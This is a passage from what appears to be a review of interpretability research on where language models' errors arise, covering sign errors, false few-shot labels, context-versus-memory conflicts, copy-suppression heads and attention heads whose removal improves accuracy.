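| Llama | 42 of 121 (35%) | 131 of 138 (95%) | 29 of 68 (43%) | 0 of 72 |
| Gemma | 33 of 84 (39%) | 74 of 126 (59%) | 2 of 131 (2%) | 6 of 62 (10%) |
| Qwen | 11 of 39 (28%) | 66 of 159 (42%) | 0 of 104 | 0 of 29 |
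| Mistral | 62 of 185 (34%) | 92 of 147 (63%) | 21 of 38 (55%) | 42 of 53 (79%) |
| Phi-4 | 6 of 173 (3%) | 2 of 176 (1%) | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 23 (4%) |

The effect depends on the direction. Across both tasks, a random direction of the same size flipped only 1 of 923 wrong minuses. The 35 percent for Llama slightly overstates the repairs, because in 9 of the 42 flips the model already favoured the correct sign in the replay and steering pushed it to the wrong one.

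These layers use the direction to represent "minus" rather than "error". Reversing an error direction should fix wrong minuses and leave right ones alone, but in all four models that responded, steering broke a larger share of the right minuses than it flipped of the wrong ones. In Llama, it broke nearly all of the right minuses and none of the right pluses. The direction carries "minus" partly by construction, since the researchers built it from the model's output weights for the two signs. The test also shows that the layers write "minus" in much the same way whether or not it is correct. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether a different direction could separate wrong minuses from right ones.

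Because steering reverses whatever the layer contributes, it should also turn pluses into minuses where the layer is an amplifier. It did this to 43 percent of Llama's wrong pluses and to none of Qwen's. Why it flipped none of Llama's right pluses is less clear. Llama's correct signs had a median final lead of about 26 logits, compared with 7 for its wrong ones, which would have made them somewhat harder to flip, but steering still flipped the right minuses.

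The results on integration by parts are more mixed. Steering flipped 21 of Llama's 26 wrong minuses and broke all 24 of its right ones. In Qwen, it flipped 13 of 35 wrong minuses without breaking any of the 50 right ones tested. Qwen's right minuses still depended on these layers, because removing the layers' push once lowered their average lead by 2.6 logits, but that lead was probably large enough to survive steering. An intervention can therefore sometimes fix errors selectively even if the direction it uses is unrelated to error. Whether it helps overall also depends on how many answers were right to begin with.

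All these figures describe a single token. At high steering strengths, full solutions often ended without a readable answer, so Agarwal and colleagues couldn't test at scale whether correcting the sign also corrects the final result.

They also tried activation patching, copying a layer's average output from correct runs into runs with a wrong sign. When they matched the runs by the sign the model wrote, patching fixed 8 of 189 errors at one layer in Llama and none at another. We would expect this if the layers do the same thing in both kinds of run. But averaging over many problems removes anything specific to one problem, so the test could have missed a difference.

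None of this explains where the error starts. An amplifier strengthens a preference that comes from somewhere else, and a stamp pushes towards minus on every problem. Agarwal and colleagues argue that an earlier mistake would have been visible in the middle layers, where the lead is usually small or negative. But their method detects information only once it has become a preference for one token over another. Information about which term the model has reached could be lost in an earlier layer, and this might not produce a preference for minus until much later.

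### Why Phi-4 barely responds

Phi-4 writes its signs in late layers, as the other models do, but steering changed almost none of them. Agarwal and colleagues predicted this before running the held-out test. Their main explanation is that Phi-4's wrong signs lead by too much. On determinants, their median lead was 17.8 logits, compared with roughly 5.5 to 7.5 for Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Steering cut the lead by a little under half, which would leave a typical Phi-4 error about 10 logits ahead. In the discovery data, the only two errors that flipped had the smallest leads, 3.5 and 3.75.

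The push towards the written sign is also spread across more layers. About 15 MLP layers contributed to it on determinants, and the two that the researchers steered supplied only 19 percent of the total. Steering does change the signs Phi-4 writes if it is strong enough. Subtracting 12 times the push at layer 37 flipped 12 of 57 wrong signs.

The paper also suggests that stamps are easier to override by steering than amplifiers are, but its results don't support this well. Llama has the clearest amplifier and Qwen the clearest stamp, yet steering flipped a larger share of wrong minuses in Llama than in Qwen on both tasks.

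### "9.8 or 9.11?"

A model can get the same numerical question right or wrong depending on the wording of the prompt. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct which is bigger, 9.8 or 9.11. The model answered correctly when "Answer:" followed the question. When the prompt put "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it, the model chose 9.11 every time.

Sandoval compared the 20 most active sparse-autoencoder features in the two formats at several layers. The formats shared only 2 of the 20 at layer 7, but 16 at layer 10 and 12 at layer 25. Some shared features were about 1.5 times as strong in the failing format. This suggests that by layer 10 the two formats mostly activate the same features at different strengths, although the shared features may not be the ones that decide the answer.

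Sandoval repaired the error by copying the output of layer 10's attention heads from the working format into the failing one. This gave the correct answer in all 1,000 runs, and copying in the other direction produced the error in all 1,000. Copying the output of a whole layer produced gibberish. The paper reports that any 8 of the layer's 16 even-numbered heads were enough for the repair, 7 never were, and no set of odd-numbered heads worked.

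The repair result of 1,000 out of 1,000 is much narrower than it looks. The runs all used the same prompt, and the model always chose its most probable token, so they are close to one observation repeated 1,000 times. Sandoval also tried four other pairs of numbers. The model already got three of them right in both formats, so they needed no repair. It got the fourth, 10.9 and 10.11, wrong in the failing format, and the repair did not fix it, so the method worked on one of the two pairs that needed it.

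The claim about odd and even heads needs replication before anyone relies on it. Heads in a transformer are numbered essentially arbitrarily, so nothing in the design makes even-numbered heads different from odd-numbered ones. The paper also contradicts itself. Its introduction says the repair needs all 32 heads, while later sections say 8 are enough. An appendix lists the "Q:" and "A:" prompt as the one that reliably works. The paper describes testing every combination of heads 50 times, which would take over 6 million runs, but it reports a total computing time of four to five hours on one GPU.

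*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) provides broader evidence that format errors involve shared components, at the level of neurons rather than whole layers. It identifies neurons that matter for arithmetic whether the problem is written in symbols, words or code. Copying the activations of about 50 of these neurons per layer from a matched run in another format corrected more than 97 percent of failed additions and subtractions, and 80 to 85 percent of failed multiplications. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

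This shows that the shared neurons can carry the right answer into a failing run, but it does not quite show that they caused the failure. If the matched run has already computed the answer, copying the neurons that hold it could fix the output no matter where the failing run went wrong.

Errors in carrying may also come from a representation shared with correct answers. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) finds that when a model adds correctly, its activations cluster around a few stable points, such as one for a digit with no carry and another for the same digit with a carry of 1. When the model gets the carry wrong, its activations tend to lie on the path between two of these points, so right and wrong carries are positions on the same path. Unlike with the wrong minuses, the activations for these errors look different from those for correct answers, because they fall in the sparse region between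 the clusters.

### Checking a finished calculation

A model that makes a mistake could still catch it afterwards. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, gave four small models short worked solutions and asked whether each solution was valid. A typical solution adds 5 apples and 8 apples, states the sum, and then repeats it in a final sentence. The researchers put an error in the sum, in the final sentence or in both.

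The models were fairly good at catching an error that appeared only in the equation or only in the sentence stating the answer, with average accuracy from about 60 to 99 percent. They did much worse when the same wrong number appeared in both, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples."

| Model | Error in the sum only | Same error in both places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
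| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 41.0% |

A model got credit for a pair of solutions only if it rejected the wrong one and accepted the correct one. The very low scores therefore mean that the models usually accepted both.

Bertolazzi and colleagues traced this to a group of attention heads that they call consistency heads. These heads compare the digits of the stated sum with those of the final answer, and attend strongly from one to the other when they match. They do this whether the matching numbers are right or wrong, so the match helps the model reach the right verdict on a correct solution, but the wrong verdict when the same wrong number appears in both places.

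Patching supports this account. On solutions with the same error in both places, the researchers replaced the attention patterns of a few consistency heads with patterns from solutions where the numbers didn't match. This greatly improved error detection in all four models. Patching random heads did not have the same effect. But the researchers multiplied the copied patterns by more than 3 and applied the change only to solutions they already knew were wrong. The same change would presumably make the model reject a correct solution too.

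All four models could compute the correct sum when asked to complete the equation. Most of that computation happens in later layers, while the consistency check happens earlier, before the correct result is fully available. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, adding the residual stream from layer 22 to the one at layer 1 raised detection of consistent errors by about 81 percentage points, with little loss in detecting errors in the sum alone. Llama improved much less. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters and checked sums of two single-digit numbers, so larger models may check their work differently.

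## Why do the same heads help with a true prompt and hurt with a false one?

The consistency heads respond when two numbers match, whether or not the numbers are right. Many other attention heads similarly copy from a prompt regardless of its accuracy, which helps if the prompt is true and hurts if it is false. But one study found a few heads that copy false labels, and removing them improved accuracy on misleading prompts and barely lowered it on correct ones. This suggests that some errors may have their own components.

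### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, give the example of a text that mentions "vintage cars" and later repeats the word "vintage". The head then predicts "cars". As Barez and colleagues explain, it needs help from a head in an earlier layer:

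1. At "cars", the earlier head records that the previous token was "vintage".
2. At the second "vintage", the induction head looks for a position with that record and finds "cars".
3. The induction head raises the logit of "cars".

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from its prompt. It notes that these heads can work even on text unlike the training data, as long as the patterns early in the text also hold later. The usual test of in-context learning is a few-shot prompt, which gives several inputs with their labels and then a new input for the model to label.

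Crosbie and Shutova tested whether correct few-shot answers depend on these heads. In one task, they showed Llama-3-8B ten short letter sequences, each labelled "Foo" if it alternated two letters and "Bar" if it was random. The model labelled new sequences with 91 percent accuracy. They then took the 1 percent of heads with the strongest induction behaviour and replaced their outputs with averages. Accuracy fell to 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When they did this to random heads in the same layers instead, accuracy was 86 percent. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zeroing every induction head in two small models reduced the models' performance to chance on artificial sequences.

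Some of this loss may occur because induction heads can also act as function-vector heads, which carry information about the task. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that the two groups overlap, and that the overlap grows as researchers remove more heads of each type.

### False induction heads

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) studied what happens when the examples in a few-shot prompt are wrong. The study gave 11 models up to 40 examples from each of 14 text classification datasets, covering tasks such as judging sentiment and detecting hate speech. The misleading prompts permuted the labels consistently, for example by labeling every positive review "negative". With 40 examples, this lowered the accuracy of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, by 28 percentage points compared with correct labels. On tasks with more than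 two labels, GPT-J increasingly chose the permuted label rather than a random wrong one, so it was following the examples.

To see where this happened, Halawi and colleagues decoded the residual stream at each layer as if it were the final one. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and permuted labels. The two accuracies then diverged sharply at what they call the critical layer, which in GPT-J lies between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that point, accuracy rose with correct labels and fell with permuted ones. They call the fall "overthinking" because stopping the model early would have given better answers.

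Late attention heads seemed to be the cause. Zeroing all of GPT-J's attention heads after layer 16 raised its accuracy with permuted labels from 37.4 to 47.6 percent, but lowered its accuracy with correct labels only from 65.5 to 64.5 percent. Zeroing the late MLP layers made almost no difference. The effect was weaker in GPT2-XL and absent in the larger GPT-NeoX, where zeroing the late heads slightly lowered accuracy with permuted labels.

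They then looked for individual heads, using a toy dataset whose examples gave vegetables the label "sport". When the new input was "beet", some heads attended to the labels that followed "tomato", "garlic" and other vegetables. They scored each head by its attention to the labels of inputs in the same class as the new one, minus its average attention to the labels of each other class. They called the highest-scoring heads false induction heads and zeroed the top five in GPT-J, about 1 percent of its heads. Across the 14 real datasets, this reduced the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels by an average of 38.9 percent, with only a small loss of accuracy when the labels were correct. Zeroing five random heads barely helped.

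The five heads also promoted the labels they attended to. On the toy dataset, they raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's, while random sets of five heads produced almost no such difference.

This is probably the best evidence that researchers can find the components behind an error and remove them easily, especially because heads chosen on a toy dataset also mattered on 14 real ones. But removing these heads left most of the gap. When only half of the labels were wrong, removing them narrowed the gap by about 15 percent on average.

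### Do these heads copy only false labels?

The score does not depend on whether a label is true. A head that attends to the labels of similar examples will promote the false label if those labels are false, and presumably the correct one if they are correct. Halawi and colleagues used only prompts with false labels to measure what the heads promote, so "false" describes the prompts better than the heads.

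Removing these heads most likely did so little harm on correct prompts because GPT-J could classify the texts without them. In the 100-question example, removing the head did harm only because the rest of the model got 30 of the true-statement questions wrong. In Crosbie and Shutova's "Foo" and "Bar" task, by contrast, the labels mean nothing without the examples, and removing induction heads lowered performance by more than 30 percentage points. The two studies used different models and selected heads differently, and neither removed the same heads in both situations, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

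Later studies of few-shot prompts describe a general copying system. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), about 20 heads in the middle layers write each example's class into the position of its label. About 90 heads in the upper layers then compare the new input's class with these records and copy the matching labels. No step in this account checks whether a label is true. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) also found heads that promote labels from the examples. These heads were sufficient for the effect but not necessary, which suggests that many heads share the function. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) identified two further groups of heads that help process false examples. If the copying system is this large, it isn't surprising that removing five heads left most of the gap.

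Halawi and colleagues also found that late layers can reduce accuracy even when the labels in the prompt are correct. With these prompts, reading the answer at the critical layer was more accurate than running the full model on most datasets.

Following permuted labels may not be an error, since someone who labels 40 positive reviews "negative" may want the model to continue in the same way. To test whether the model simply learns new names for the classes, Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". The early layers then did no better than chance, although they had done better with the meaningful labels. So a label's ordinary meaning affects how the model processes it, but whether the final answer is wrong depends on what the user wanted.

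### Context heads and memory heads

If a prompt states the wrong capital of a country, the model can repeat the error or give the capital it has stored. Earlier work had sorted attention heads into context heads, which promote the prompt's answer, and memory heads, which promote the stored one. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested whether heads keep these roles when the false claim takes a different form.

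Gemma-2b was asked for capital cities. Some prompts contained a single false sentence, and others contained a coherent false passage with supporting detail. The table shows the four most influential context heads on the single-sentence prompts and their effects on the probability of each answer.

| Head | Prompt's answer, false sentence | Prompt's answer, false passage | Stored answer, false sentence | Stored answer, false passage |
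|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

The last two heads' effects on both answers change sign when a false passage replaces the false sentence, even though the question and the kind of answer stay the same.

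The paper is unclear about what the signs of the numbers mean. Its text calls these context heads, but the caption describes the numbers as changes from removing each head. If the caption is right, a positive number for the prompt's answer would mean that the head had been suppressing that answer. The effects of two of the four heads reverse under either interpretation.

Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they zeroed whole attention and MLP layers. Nearly every removal lowered the probability of the correct answer when the prompt had no false statement, and nearly every removal raised it when the prompt included a false passage. General damage to the model could produce much of this pattern, since a probability that starts near zero can hardly fall. The results for individual heads are more informative, because two of the heads had effects in the same direction in both conditions.

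The cause of the reversal is less certain. A coherent passage is more persuasive than a single sentence, but it is also longer. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested the same kind of prompt on 31 models, though not on Gemma. Replacing the false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 more likely to give the prompt's answer. In Pythia-2.8B, however, inserting unrelated text about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 29 to 93 percent. In Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, unrelated text often had the opposite effect. Rewording only the question changed how often Qwen3-14B gave the stored answer by as much as 95 percentage points. A list of context heads based on one template may therefore not apply to another, even when the false claim stays the same.

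### Why removing more heads can do worse

Li and colleagues next looked for heads whose individual removal made Gemma more likely to give the correct stored answer, and removed several of them together. With a false passage in the prompt, the correct answer had a probability of 0.03 before any heads were removed. Removing the best head raised it to 0.12 and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it to only 0.14.

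One proposed explanation uses a toy transformer with two layers and one attention head in each. The model must do two tasks: repeat a token that followed a trigger word earlier in the text, and recall the answer associated with a subject. The first head records which token came before each position. The second head can then attend to the token that followed the trigger and copy it, as an induction head does, or attend to the subject and write the stored answer.

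When a prompt contains both an answer to copy and a cue for a stored fact, the two signals compete and the stronger one determines the answer. If copying wins, both heads look like context heads. Removing the first head stops the second from finding the token that followed the trigger, so the second switches to recalling the fact. Removing the second head as well destroys the stored answer that the intervention was meant to restore.

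Li and colleagues show that ordinary training can produce a head with both functions in a toy model. In that model, the head's parameters stay fixed and the input determines which function dominates, so role reversal needs no special mechanism. The model has far fewer parts than Gemma, so it shows only that removals might interfere in this way.

### Running the model twice

Their remedy, Just Run Twice (JuICE), tries to avoid both problems. It selects heads using four examples that span different kinds of conflict, and keeps only those that don't work against the desired answer in any of them. It then proceeds in two runs:

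1. Run the model normally and save the outputs of the selected heads.
2. Run it again, adding a scaled version of each saved output to the same head. The scale can be positive, to strengthen a head's original contribution, or negative, to counteract it.

The saved outputs come from a run without any adjustments. With a single run, changing an early head also changes what later heads compute, so adjusting a later head may no longer have the intended effect.

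The researchers tested this on six sets of facts, including capitals, book authors and company founders. The table gives Gemma's average accuracy, always counting the true fact as the correct answer.

| Method | No false statement | False sentence | False passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Earlier head-removal method | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| Selected heads, one run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
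| Selected heads, two runs | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

The two-run method almost eliminated the effect of false prompts and, on average, did not reduce accuracy when there was no false statement. In Llama-2-7B, accuracy with a false passage rose from 0.2 to 83 percent. The researchers selected the heads using only facts about capitals, but the selection also worked for unrelated facts.

This works much better than removing context heads, but it doesn't make the model favour whichever source is correct. Li and colleagues also used the method to favour the prompt over memory, which raised Gemma's average accuracy from 45 to 66 percent on five datasets where the prompt's answer was correct. The user must decide in advance which source to trust. A model set to favour memory would presumably reject a true update along with a false passage.

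### Heads that suppress copying

Some heads instead counteract copying. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small (L10H7). Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. L10H7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers its logit, which helps make "war" the top prediction. McDougall and colleagues call this behaviour copy suppression and attribute 76.9 percent of the head's effect on ordinary web text to it.

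L10H7 lowers the right answer when that answer is copied from earlier in the prompt. In a common test, a sentence mentions John and Mary and then describes Mary giving something away, and the model must name the recipient, John. Three heads copy "John" to the output. L10H7 and a similar head in the next layer, L11H10, then make "John" less likely, but not by enough to change the answer. Earlier studies of such tasks had found heads that consistently favoured the wrong answer, but had not established what those heads did elsewhere.

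With a false prompt, the same two heads support the correct answer. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 Small 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model gave the false answer more probability than the stored one in 96 percent of cases. L10H7 and L11H10 supplied about 70 percent of the total effect favoring the stored answer. They attended to "Google" and lowered its logit, without particularly raising the logit of "Apple".

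Removing both heads reduced the share of prompts on which "Apple" won from 4.1 to 0.65 percent. Multiplying their attention to the false answer by five raised that share to 50 percent. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised the share from 30 to 50 percent.

L10H7 and L11H10 lower the word that earlier layers are about to copy, whether it is "John" or "Google", so their role doesn't seem to change between prompts. Boosting them across all prompts would therefore probably damage answers like "John". They could lower "Google" without any information about who made the iPhone. Some users would count "Google" as the right answer, because "Redefine" can mean that the model should accept the new claim.

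Copy suppression also causes some self-repair. When McDougall and colleagues removed the three heads that copy "John", L10H7 and L11H10 had less to suppress, so their negative contributions shrank. This accounted for 39 percent of the self-repair in this task. L10H7 may also be useful when it lowers the score of a correct answer, because removing its direct contribution changed the model from overconfident to underconfident.

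The detailed evidence comes from GPT-2 Small. McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker signs of copy suppression in Pythia models. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* reports about two dozen heads that make the model less likely to output the most recent label in the prompt, which may be a related mechanism.

### Conflicts between two stored facts

A model can also have conflicting facts in its memory, with no false statement in the prompt. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) created such conflicts by training four models on biographies of invented people. For 1,000 of these people, the training data contained two biographies that differed in one fact, such as where the person went to university. The researchers also trained the models on conflicting statements about real subjects.

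In GPT-2 XL, the conflict became visible only around layer 40 of 48. Until then, the model's next-word predictions became more certain through the layers, much as they did in a copy trained without the contradictions. In the last layers, the predictions became less certain in the model trained on conflicting facts, but even more certain in the copy. The other three models showed a similar pattern.

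For each person, Pham and colleagues selected the 30 heads that contributed most to each of the two answers. Many heads were on both lists, and excluding them left an average of 7 to 14 out of 30 for invented people, depending on the model, and 5 to 11 for real subjects. A head on both lists doesn't necessarily favour either answer, since it might raise the logits of universities in general.

This overlap affects how well removing heads works. In OPT-2.7B, zeroing all 30 heads behind the model's answer made the model give its other stored answer for 48 percent of invented people. Zeroing only the heads specific to that answer did so for 99 percent. For real subjects, both methods switched about half of the answers.

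The two-run method did better here too. When Pham and colleagues used it to strengthen only the heads specific to the other answer, it switched at least 97 percent of answers about invented people in every model, and between 56 and 87 percent of answers about real subjects. Each switch was from one stored answer to another, and for the invented people neither answer is true, so the results measure control over which of the conflicting answers the model gives rather than correction of errors.

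Pham and colleagues also searched for heads that resolve such conflicts in general. They patched the heads that were among the top contributors in at least half of the cases. This switched at most 52 percent of answers about invented people and 29 percent about real subjects, and far fewer in some models. They conclude that a dedicated conflict circuit is unlikely, but acknowledge that their search was coarse and left out MLP layers.

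### Do falsehoods need attention heads to spread?

Most of the studies of individual heads used small models, but larger models also follow false prompts. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) placed a false sentence before each of 450 questions about subjects ranging from obscure to famous. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 98 percent. When the models had first given their own answers, these rates fell to 85 and 84 percent. Telling five models to use their own knowledge reduced the rates to between 6 and 71 percent. The way a prompt presents a false claim therefore strongly affects how often these larger models follow it too, though the study didn't examine their components.

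In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) tested whether attention itself makes models more likely to repeat falsehoods. They compared Pythia models with Mamba models of similar size, trained on the same data. Mamba has no attention heads and carries information forward in a running state. The researchers hid a false statement about one of 111 facts among unrelated true statements, then asked the models about that fact.

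Pythia repeated the falsehood more often than Mamba in all four pairs with at least about 400 million parameters. With texts of 31 lines, the rates were 96 percent for Pythia and 29 percent for Mamba at 1.4 billion parameters, and 96 and 76 percent at 2.8 billion. The difference remained among facts that both models had answered correctly without the text.

Pythia also used true statements well. When the text supplied a fact that Pythia-1B could not produce on its own, the model answered correctly in 83 of 84 cases. Mamba often did too, with 14 of 14 correct at 790 million parameters and 7 of 8 at 2.8 billion, so its resistance to falsehoods wasn't simply a failure to use the text. But the samples at the larger sizes are very small, because those models could already produce most of the facts on their own.

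The prompts began with two worked examples instructing the model to answer only from the text, so a model that repeated the false statement was following instructions. Mamba's lower rate of repeating it may therefore partly reflect weaker instruction following. Mamba-2.8B, which has no attention heads, still repeated the false statement in about three-quarters of the longer texts, so attention heads can't be necessary for this kind of error.

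## Does a component keep its role when the task changes?

A false prompt changes what the text claims but usually leaves the task the same. When the task itself changes, models still reuse many of the same components, and a component that helps with one task can hurt performance on another. The amount of reuse researchers find depends heavily on whether they look at layers, heads or neurons.

### Two tasks that share most of their heads

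*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In the first, the naming task from the work on copy suppression, the model must name the person who receives something. In the second, the model must give the colour of one of three objects listed in the prompt. Both tasks require the model to pick one item from several in the text and copy it.

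The two circuits contained 32 important attention heads between them, and 25 of these were in both. The heads that copy the answer to the output were largely the same. The circuits differed mainly in how other heads direct these copying heads. In the naming task, three "inhibition heads" turn the copying heads away from the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. In the colour task, a different set of heads directs them towards the object in the question.

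The inhibition heads were still active in the colour task, but they attended to the right and wrong colours alike. Replacing their output with that from another prompt improved the answer margin by 1 to 3 percent, so their original output was slightly harmful. GPT-2 Medium always ranked the right name above the wrong one in the naming task but chose the right colour only 49.6 percent of the time.

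Merullo and colleagues then forced the inhibition heads, and a fourth head that lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7 percent with no new errors, though this isn't a usable repair because it requires knowing which colours are wrong. The copying heads also attended less to the wrong options, as they do in the naming task. The inhibition heads therefore seem to do the same job in both tasks, and they fail in the colour task because they attend to the wrong places.

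Even within one task, a head's behaviour can depend on how researchers test it. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) added extra mentions of the correct name to the naming task in GPT-2 Small. The published circuit works by suppressing repeated names, so it should fail when both names are repeated. With two extra mentions, the full model's margin fell from 3.5 to 1.2 logits, but the circuit on its own stayed at about 3.2. When they searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, they found all the same heads, with at least 85 percent of the connections in common.

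The circuit did better than the whole model because researchers isolate a circuit by replacing everything outside it with averages. This left the heads that detect repeated names connected only to the wrong name. One inhibition head divides its attention between the two names in the full model, but in the isolated circuit it attended mostly to the wrong name and steered the copying heads away from it. A head's role in an isolated circuit may therefore differ from its role in the full model.

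### Writers and cancellers

Wang looked systematically for heads that oppose correct answers, using Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. The models again had to infer a hidden rule from four examples and use it to label a pair of numbers A or B. In one family of rules, the label depends on a comparison, such as whether the sum is greater than 7, and in the other, on whether the sum is divisible by a particular number.

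Wang assigned roles to the heads and tested them in three steps:

1. Measure each head's direct contribution to the correct label, and subtract its average contribution when the labels in the examples are shuffled. This step, together with a ranking by the size of the raw contribution, left 20 to 30 candidate heads for each model and family of rules.
2. Take pairs of prompts that end in the same question but follow different rules. Copy one head's direct contribution from the first run into the second, and measure how far the margin moves towards its value in the first run.
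3. Fix the roles, then zero each group of heads on 500 new prompts.

The score in the second step is an average over the pairs of prompts:

score = (margin after copying − margin in second run) / (margin in first run − margin in second run)

Heads that scored at least +0.05 are "writers", which support the correct label, and those that scored −0.05 or below are "cancellers", which oppose it. Across the six combinations of model and rule family, Wang found 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head twice if it had a role in both families.

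The table shows how the mean margin changed, in logits, when Wang zeroed each group, and what removing the cancellers did to accuracy.

| Model and rules | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed | Accuracy before and after removing cancellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, comparison | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% → 61.4% |
| 1B, comparison | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% → 60.0% |
| 1.4B, comparison | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% → 65.4% |
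| 410M, divisibility | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% → 59.0% |
| 1B, divisibility | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% → 58.2% |
| 1.4B, divisibility | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% → 59.8% |

Removing the cancellers raised accuracy in all six cases, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, or 12 to 34 prompts out of 500. In the first row, the two groups offset each other, so someone who removed all 14 heads together would have concluded that they did nothing.

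Ranking heads by the size of their effect can also be misleading. Wang listed the 20 heads in each model whose removal changed the margin most in either direction. For the comparison rules, the lists included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. For the divisibility rules, they included 16 of the 27 writers but only 1 of the 13 cancellers.

The accuracy gains are less reliable than the changes in margin because these models were barely solving the task. If Wang drew the rules and number pairs evenly, always giving the label for "condition not met" would score about 61 percent on the comparison rules and 71 percent on the divisibility rules, and none of the intact models did better than that. Zeroing some heads might therefore raise accuracy just by pushing the model towards the more common label.

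Mean ablation is a useful check because it keeps any constant push that a head makes towards one label. Removing the cancellers this way still raised the mean margin in all six cases, by 0.09 to 0.29 logits, but the change in accuracy ranged from −0.2 to +7.4 points. The cancellers therefore seem to oppose the correct label, but it is less certain how many wrong answers this causes.

### The same cancellers on other tasks

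When Wang applied the groups found on one family of rules to the other family, writers and cancellers kept their opposing effects in all three models. The results were less uniform when the smallest model had to supply antonyms or capital cities.

The six cancellers from the comparison rules supported the correct antonym by 1.56 logits, while the three from the divisibility rules had no clear effect on antonyms. Both groups still opposed the correct capital. Removing one group raised the correct capital's logit by 0.14, and removing the other raised it by 0.23.

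All three divisibility cancellers are among the six from the comparison rules. Most of the support for antonyms must therefore come from the other three heads or from interactions among the six. The one head Wang followed individually, head 4 in layer 11, supported antonyms by only 0.07 logits and had almost no effect on capitals.

This is suggestive evidence of role reversal, but the measure changed along with the task. Wang measured the margin between two labels for the number rules, but only the correct answer's logit for antonyms and capitals. Removing six heads could lower the logits of many words at once without changing the model's choice. Measuring the margin between the correct antonym and a plausible wrong one would show whether the heads' role reversed.

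The heads may also do the same job in every task, even if it looks different from one task to another. Almost all of the negative contribution from head 4 in layer 11 came from what it read at the labels of the examples, and most cancellers have a writer in an earlier layer. Copy suppression could produce this pattern without any change of role. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways a shared head may change between tasks. The facts it responds to may differ, and so may the effect of its output on later components. Wang's removals can't show which of these changes occurred.

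### Why training might leave harmful heads in place

In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) offer one possible reason why training didn't weaken the few heads whose removal improves a model. They first showed that such harmful heads are easy to find in three newer models with about 3 billion parameters each. For each task, they removed each head in turn, took the ten whose removal helped most, and tested all combinations of up to three of them. They then measured the best combination on new questions.

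Accuracy rose in all 12 pairings of model and task. The largest gain was SmolLM3's on arithmetic, from 70.4 to 83.5 percent. Llama-3.2-3B gained 6.3 points on arithmetic and 5.2 on coding, and the other nine gains were between 1.3 and 2.5 points.

To explain how such heads could arise, Nguyen and colleagues analysed a toy attention model with three heads and two tasks. Both tasks include an input U, which is either +1 or −1. Task A requires the model to ignore U, while task B requires it to multiply U by a number *a*. The toy model must use the same multiplier, *w*, for both. The average squared errors due to U are:

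- for task A, *w*²
- for task B, (*w* − *a*)²

The total error is smallest when *w* = *a*/2, which leaves each task with an error of *a*²/4. Nguyen and colleagues prove that training from small random weights puts almost all of each input's effect into one head. With probability 4/9, the head that handles U handles neither of the other two inputs. In that case, removing the head sets *w* to nearly zero. The error on task A almost disappears, and the error on task B rises to about *a*², four times its previous value.

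The head in this example gives the best available compromise between the two tasks, so it isn't a training failure. In a real language model, the prompt usually identifies the task, which leaves less need to compromise. The main experiments tested each removal only on the task used to select it. They don't show whether removing the heads that harm SmolLM3's arithmetic would make the model worse at something else, as the toy model would predict.

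### Do circuits belong to particular tasks?

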